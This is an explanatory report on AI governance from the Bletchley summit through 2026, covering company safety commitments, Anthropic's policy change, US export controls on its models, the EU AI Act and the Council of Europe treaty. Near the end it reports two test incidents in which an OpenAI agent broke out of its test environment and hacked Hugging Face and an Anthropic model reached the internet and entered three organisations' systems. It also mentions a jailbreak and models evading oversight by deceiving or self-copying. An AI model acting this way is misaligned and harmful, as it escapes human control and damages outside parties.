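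Sunak had proposed an expert panel modelled on the IPCC. The governments at Bletchley settled for a report on the state of the science, led by Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them, but makes no policy recommendations. Governments can use it as a common starting point but are not obliged to act on it.

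### Extinction or present harms

Critics made two complaints about both letters. The first was that the signatories were advertising. In the critics' view, warning that language models might soon threaten humanity exaggerated what the models could do, and the publicity could benefit the companies selling them. This criticism fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, since the people selling the leading models signed the statement but not the letter. It is also weaker than it looked in 2023, because AI has advanced a great deal since then. Whatever the signatories' motives, their expectation of rapid progress no longer looks like hype, though that progress does not settle whether AI could cause extinction.

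The other complaint was that talk of extinction drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that the public should worry about what companies were doing "in the name of 'A.I.'" and not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. US Vice President Kamala Harris made the point more gently in London during the summit. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health insurance, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

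Martin shares this concern because of the history of cyber security. In its early years, governments prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, and paid too little attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. Effort is limited, so governments can neglect a real problem while preparing for an unlikely one. People who think AI could cause extinction would answer that such a catastrophe leaves no chance to correct the mistake.

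Many signatories rejected the choice between tackling present harms and future ones. Hendrycks said in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that governments should deal with misinformation and malicious use while confronting the risk to human existence. McKibben, who had spent decades campaigning on climate change, told Meyer that the world had ignored climate warnings 35 years earlier and that he hoped it would deal with one of these problems in time. Most of the pause signatories who answered Struckman and Kupiec talked about misinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power, and did not expect an apocalypse.

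What governments did next offers evidence for both sides. The summit's organisers left most civil society groups off the guest list, and many of those groups met at the British Library instead. The groups the government had consulted beforehand raised deepfakes, discrimination and jobs, but it kept the summit mainly on frontier risks. Clifford assured members of the UK Parliament that bias counted as a safety risk too, yet the institute stopped working on it just over a year later. Ministers attributed the change to a new focus on national security and crime, so the letters are not an obvious cause. Outside Britain, attention to extreme risks did not crowd out other concerns. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models, and the EU later passed a law covering AI in hiring, policing and credit.

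On the five-step scale, the pause letter got an unusual amount of attention and briefly reached the official agenda, mostly as a proposal that American lawmakers dismissed. The extinction statement gained a firmer place on the agenda through Sunak. The summit led to public promises and one lasting change in conduct: a government body now tests models that companies used to test without it. The statement probably made this easier for Sunak to justify, but Clifford and the taskforce were already at work and might have achieved much of it anyway.

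## Companies' safety promises to governments

The governments at Bletchley promised one another little more than cooperation. AI companies made more specific promises, all voluntary, first to the White House in July 2023 and then at the next international summit, in Seoul in May 2024. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had dropped its most demanding promise, and the US government had used export law to make the company withdraw two models.

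### What the companies promised

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail the eight commitments the White House asked for. The Seoul promises are in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| | White House commitments | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) |
|---|---|---|
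| Signatories | July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu. Four more joined later |
| Main promises | Test models for dangers; share information about risks; protect models from theft; reward outsiders who report flaws; mark AI-generated sound and images; report what models can and can't do; research harm to society; use AI on problems such as climate change | Publish a safety framework; set thresholds for intolerable risk; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below them |
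| Deadline | None; the promises hold until laws cover the same subjects | Framework due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025 |
| Who checks | Nobody | Nobody; companies explain how outsiders take part, if at all |

The first seven companies to make the White House promises applied them only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the promises did not cover GPT-4 or its existing rivals. The companies that joined in September promised to apply them to any model more powerful than their own best one.

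At Seoul, companies jointly promised for the first time to hold back a model in some circumstances. Each company would set its own thresholds for doing so, with advice from its government where appropriate. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the agreement but said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported.

There was already some reason to doubt that companies would keep such promises. At Bletchley, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access.

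### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

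Companies scored best on marking AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because half of the companies made no such models and so had nothing to mark. The other half averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise. Every company also reported what its models could do, which it would have wanted to tell customers anyway.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score for protecting them was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, although some of those build few models of their own. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

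A low score may not mean that a company broke its promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights from theft. If it protects them well but discloses nothing, it gets the same zero as a company that leaves them unprotected.

High scores are also hard to interpret, partly because the promises were vague. The two scorers disagreed on about a quarter of their judgments. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, even though the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. The study can't show how much of the promised work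 the companies would have done anyway.

To address these problems, it recommends that governments word promises precisely, fit them to what each company does, and require companies to publish evidence that they have kept them.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The main Seoul promise was easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025, out of twenty signatories at the time. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen.

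Six organisations had published nothing: 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu of China, Mistral of France, Inflection of the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

In a typical framework, a company names the catastrophes its models might contribute to, mainly biological attacks, cyberattacks and AI that operates beyond human control. It then describes the tests that would reveal such abilities and the level of ability at which it would act. It also lists the safeguards it would add at that level, such as stronger protection for the model's weights or limits on what users can ask for. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria.

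Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released their safety policies before the Seoul summit, according to METR's 2024 edition, so the summit didn't prompt all twelve. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, and it's hard to think of another reason for that timing. A specific task with a deadline seems to have worked better than the general promises of 2023.

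### Paris and Delhi

Governments had planned to spend the months after the Seoul summit working on severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), they recognised that a future model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself, and committed to work with companies on safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the thresholds for dangerous models would follow in France.

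France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and used it to attract investment and promote AI that serves the public. Dozens of countries, including China and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vance gave his speech on opportunity at the same meeting.

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. Companies there voluntarily committed to share anonymised findings about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Both commitments could be useful, especially in countries whose languages AI companies have neglected. But unlike the Seoul promise, which could in principle stop a model, neither requires a company to delay one.

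One advantage of the change was that more countries took part. Many of them had no frontier companies and cared more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, welcome the growth but argue that it should not come at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI. They blame the drift partly on each host setting its own agenda and on the lack of a permanent secretariat to track what earlier summits agreed. They propose technical meetings alongside the main summits and a more durable secretariat.

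### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Days after the Delhi summit, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had been the model for many of the other frameworks since its publication in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy set levels of ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

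Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over military contracts the same day, but no public evidence links the two events.

Competition is the usual explanation for why no company paused in 2023, and Anthropic gave the same reason for narrowing its safety pledge. The company wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, also reports that the company had hoped for an industry consensus on the risks that never formed. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

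The argument is reasonable if the careful company would otherwise stay at the front and use its position to make AI safer. But every company can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none will pause. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to hold back matters most when rivals are pulling ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic was right to admit its situation, but that breaking its word harms a company even when it has a strong reason.

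Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, reviews by outside experts and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. Outsiders may learn more from these than they did from the old policy. Anthropic can also change them easily, and it lists three further versions of the policy by the end of May. In November, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but it did so voluntarily.

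The deleted commitment closely resembled the promise Anthropic and fifteen other companies had made at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain. Whether the new policy breaks that promise depends on how one interprets Anthropic's thresholds, and the governments at Seoul did not appoint anyone to interpret them.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump took office promising to free AI companies from regulation. But in April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that officials began to see new models as a security problem. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity.

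The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets out how developers can give the government early access to AI models. Officials develop a secret test of how well models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They may also work with officials to choose those partners.

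All of this is formally voluntary. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was overseeing models, saying that oversight could have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

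The Congressional Research Service, which advises US legislators, accepted that description in July. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it worried that the scheme might be too weak, since a major developer could decline to take part and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### Eighteen days without Fable

By then, the government had shown that it had other means. On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The restriction covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

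Amazon reportedly prompted this. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's security researchers found a "jailbreak", a way around the models' safeguards, and that its chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. Lutnick's letter followed about a day later. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, which is a reason for caution about relying on its account alone.

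Anthropic and the US government disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to every company, none could release a new model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses. The government has not published its technical evidence, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

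The legal basis was also uncertain. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers someone who only types questions to a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use. Lutnick added that he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments.

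These conditions closely resemble the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, which also covered testing for dangers and sharing information with the government. But a company that broke those promises risked only bad publicity.

### Had a voluntary scheme become licensing?

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a wider release in July.

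Critics from both sides of American politics concluded that the government was now licensing AI models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says its author's prediction that the order would work as an involuntary approval scheme was "proven correct". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It argues that no single step amounted to licensing but that the steps together did, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

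In legal terms, the administration did not contradict itself. A writer for Just Security argued that the president could not create a licensing scheme without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly stop one. The order also disclaims licensing only for its own section on frontier models, and Commerce used a different law against Anthropic.

But a company deciding whether to release a model has to consider what officials might do, as well as what the law allows them to do. The first lawsuit over Fable came eleven days into the shutdown, and a court victory months later would not bring back customers who had moved to a rival. The critics' description seems right for OpenAI in June and July 2026, when it had a model ready, officials asked it to wait, and it released the model widely only once they agreed.

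The evidence does not yet cover the whole industry, and other companies may be negotiating with officials before every release or hardly at all. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who could see it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent assessments.

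"Licensing" is a generous term for the new approvals, because an ordinary licensing law has published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, fears that a president could use such a system to favour political allies or companies in which his family has invested. The administration's hostility to Anthropic since the Pentagon dispute makes that fear easier to understand, though the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

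Several of those involved want Congress to replace these improvised arrangements with a law. Rasser proposes an agency that would have emergency powers over dangerous models and safeguards against capture by industry. In the statement announcing the withdrawal, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process that Congress has set out in law.

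On the five-step scale, the White House commitments reached the step of a public promise, and nobody has shown how much they changed what companies did. The Seoul commitments reached the step of changed conduct, because several companies wrote frameworks that they would probably not have written by then, but the companies' pledge to hold back dangerous models is still only a promise. The frameworks also gave legislators in the EU, California and New York something to build on, according to GovAI. The export controls changed conduct within hours, but the government imposed them on its own initiative and withdrew them before the end of the month.

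## General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has put into law much of what companies only promised in Washington and Seoul. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models. This is the EU's legal term for models that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into their products. The first draft had no such duties. Campaigners asked for them, and most of the industry resisted. An unusual amount of what both sides told officials is now public.

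### A draft organised by purpose

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most of the rest alone. A language model has no single use, so it didn't fit any category. A firm that used one to rank job applicants would have had to meet the requirements, but the company that built the model would not. In *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, Madiega (2023) told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that scientists had warned of this loophole.

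The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet, each write their own version of a Commission proposal and then negotiate a common text. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, suggested an article on general-purpose systems that largely confirmed the exemption for developers. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to be covered and drafted its own articles. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) would require developers to assess foreseeable misuse, tell customers about safety, register their systems and pass an outside inspection before selling them. The institute argued that a single flaw in a model could spread to hundreds of products. It also argued that small European firms could not make American models comply with the law when only the American developers knew how the models worked. Ten civil society groups asked for similar duties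 in October 2022, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

OpenAI lobbied in the other direction. Perrigo (2023) used freedom of information requests to obtain the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting with the company for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. At the meeting, OpenAI's staff expressed concern that officials would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. The company followed up in September with a seven-page paper. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of its language model at the time. It asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work.

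The Council's version of December 2022 applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the Commission to work out the details later. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, blames this delay on lobbying by American technology companies.

### The Parliament's version

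ChatGPT, released a few days before the Council settled its position, made the question more urgent. In March 2023 the two MEPs in charge of the Act, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each had four. On the other side, researchers argued against exempting developers in a policy brief with 57 signatories, according to the Mozilla Foundation.

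The Parliament adopted its version on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers. This version no longer treated ChatGPT as high-risk by default. Instead, a new Article 28b would require developers of "foundation models" to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that a machine had made the content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

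Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for." The text dropped the amendment that OpenAI had opposed and added an exemption for AI that merely assists human decisions. Both changes closely match OpenAI's requests, but Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and the conservative MEP Axel Voss had objected that the March proposal would cover many harmless activities. OpenAI also ended up with duties that were not in the 2021 draft.

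### What companies sent to governments

Negotiations on the common text were private, so the papers that companies sent to national governments are valuable evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory got several from Sweden through freedom of information requests. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not yet on the market. Google and Microsoft asked to delete the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta sent a 134-page table that set its wording beside the versions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The US government also suggested edits, one of which would require experts who check models to be only "sufficiently" independent.

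On 13 October, Microsoft argued for rules on "only the most capable category of models". Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate level for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory takes the timing as proof that Microsoft had inside information. Microsoft may have had it, but in early September Google had suggested concentrating on the most capable models, so the idea was already circulating.

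Industry had far more access to the Commission than civil society did. In roughly the first nine months of 2023, Google alone had ten meetings on AI with senior Commission officials, while all civil society groups together had twelve. MEPs held two-thirds of their 277 meetings on AI with industry. The group's hostility to big technology companies matters little for these figures, which come from official registers. It matters more when the group infers from the meetings that companies got their way.

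### France, Germany and Italy object

The most effective opposition came from two small European companies. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised and lobbied for Mistral, a French developer founded that spring. He helped organise a letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Parliament's rules would damage Europe's competitiveness. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) reports that Aleph Alpha, Mistral's German counterpart, met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company argued for regulating the uses of AI but not the models. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI company, boasted after a dinner with President Macron that the government had announced his idea within a week.

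In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in a joint paper. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish technical data sheets on their models, and binding rules would apply to how people used them, Agence Europe reported. The three governments hoped that lighter rules would let European developers catch up with American ones. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue, and AI experts warned the German government that dropping the rules on models would be a historic failure.

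Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

| Version | What developers of general-purpose models would have to do |
|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Nothing specific |
| Council, December 2022 | Meet some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Deal with foreseeable risks of every foundation model |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties |
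| Final Act | Document every model; assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones; face fines for failures |

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the result "perfectly manageable". Corporate Europe Observatory saw it as a victory for industry, because the duty to assess risks now applied only to models above a threshold that GPT-4 alone had passed. It also suspects that Mistral did Microsoft's "dirty work", because the two companies announced a partnership in February 2024. Nobody has shown that the partnership influenced Mistral's lobbying, and Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

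But the three governments failed to keep the models free of all binding duties. The final Act covers general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted since 2022. It also drops the separate category of foundation models and uses only "general-purpose AI". Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, had recommended treating the two together, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. The institute had also wanted inspection by an outside body before sale, but didn't get it. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

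### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers that release their models openly are exempt from some of these duties.

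The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. Examples include help with biological weapons and AI that escapes human control.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the Act's threshold of 10^25. With 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

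The company can do this sum before training begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, according to PPC Land. It must also:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

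The two versions in the example would probably be about equally dangerous, yet only one triggers these duties. The Commission itself calls computing power an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, as Slaughter and May point out. Better training methods can also make a model more capable without more operations. The advantage of the threshold is that a company can calculate in advance whether its model will cross it, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The Act also lets the Commission add a dangerous model below the threshold, and lets a developer argue that its model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

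### A code that outside researchers wrote

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice. Nearly a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP now at Stanford, chaired the one on how companies should govern risk. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright.

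The chairs published three drafts, took comments on each and finished the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a company to write a safety framework, much as companies had promised at Seoul, and to send it to the Commission's AI Office. The office can ask whether the company is following the framework, which no government could do under the Seoul promises.

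Civil society groups objected to how the chairs drafted the code, as well as to its content. Developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that big technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" from early on, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Meyer (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission was weakening its rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. They complained, among other things, that the latest draft made assessing some risks optional, including risks to fundamental rights and elections. The final code brought fundamental rights back into the process for identifying risks, but the risks that every company must examine are still only weapons of mass destruction,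 cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

Meta refused to sign the code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. OpenAI (2026) describes itself as the first American developer to sign. The Commission's first list had 26 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no leading Chinese developer signed.

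Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show in some other way that it complies, and may face more questions from the AI Office. This makes the code different from the promises of 2023 and 2024.

### The campaign to "stop the clock"

A week before the code came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for a two-year pause, as Cooley's *European CEOs Urge Brussels to Halt Landmark AI Act* reports. The pause would cover both high-risk uses and general-purpose models, and they argued that unclear and overlapping rules were holding European companies back. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. The duties for models began to apply on schedule on 2 August 2025,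 and Mistral signed the code despite its request for a delay.

In November, however, the Commission itself proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses. It said that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Campaigners suspected other reasons, and *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, matched parts of the proposal with technology companies' requests. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025.

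Talks on the amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, broke down in the spring of 2026, mainly over industrial products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The Parliament's centre-right, backed by Germany, wanted machinery and medical devices to follow their own sectors' safety laws instead of the AI Act. Several governments and the centre-left refused. The negotiators later reached a deal, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

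| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Unchanged |

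The executives had asked for a 24-month delay. The amendments delayed the rules for most high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12, but did not delay the rules for models. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause. The amendments also ban, from December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

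It's hard to tell how much the letter contributed. The standards really were late, and the Trump administration and the German government were also pressing for lighter rules. The duties for models probably survived because they already applied and most large developers had accepted the code. Mythos may also have helped by making it harder to propose looser rules for advanced models. The Parliament invited Anthropic to a hearing on the model's hacking abilities that same spring.

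### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes informal talks with companies as the "first tool of choice" and these powers as a backup. The AI Office has a small staff for this task. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in the spring.

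Two incidents that summer gave the AI Office its first big cases. An OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own, broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during tests and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed what had happened and handed over documents voluntarily. The office found this insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies partly on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

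On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers point out that both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The Commission's guidelines support that view because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, but the guidelines don't bind the courts. The defence would also be weaker if the companies were testing a model that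 was already on the market.

If the courts accept the defence, the law will have a serious gap, because an agent that breaks out during a test can do as much damage as one that customers are using. In 2023 Microsoft asked for an exemption for models not yet on the market, and the final definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. Microsoft's lobbying may have helped, but the Council's December 2022 version already exempted research.

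The rules on general-purpose models have reached the "binding rule" step on the five-step scale. Campaigners deserve some of the credit, since they proposed detailed duties for developers six months before ChatGPT made the subject urgent. Companies' influence is easier to trace, in the dropped amendments and the high threshold for the strictest duties. There are early signs of changed conduct, because developers now answer to the AI Office about risks they used to assess for themselves. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, whether they also contain their models better.

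## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The EU's AI Act applies only to the EU market. A wider group of countries, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, negotiated an AI treaty through the Council of Europe, which opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. It was the first international AI treaty meant to be legally binding. More than two years later, it is still not in force, because it needs five ratifications and only the EU has ratified it.

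### Who negotiated it

The Council of Europe is a separate organisation from the EU, and from the Council in which EU governments negotiated the AI Act. It has 46 members, including Britain, and exists to promote human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK signs first treaty on AI and human rights*. All 27 EU countries are members. The EU can pass laws that companies have to obey, while the Council of Europe writes treaties that each member can decide whether to join. Its members have agreed on more than 200 treaties and related texts since 1949, according to Europe Watchdog's *Council of Europe Treaties*. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets people take a government to a court in Strasbourg.

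According to the Council of Europe, work on the AI treaty began in 2019, when a committee studied whether one was feasible. A second committee drafted the text between June 2022 and March 2024, and ministers adopted it that May. The process took about five years, less than half the time governments have spent discussing autonomous weapons.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists eleven states that took part in the negotiations besides the Council's members and the EU. Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China did not take part, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in 2022. Another 68 participants represented civil society, universities and industry. As observers, they could argue for particular wording, but only governments could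 agree to it.

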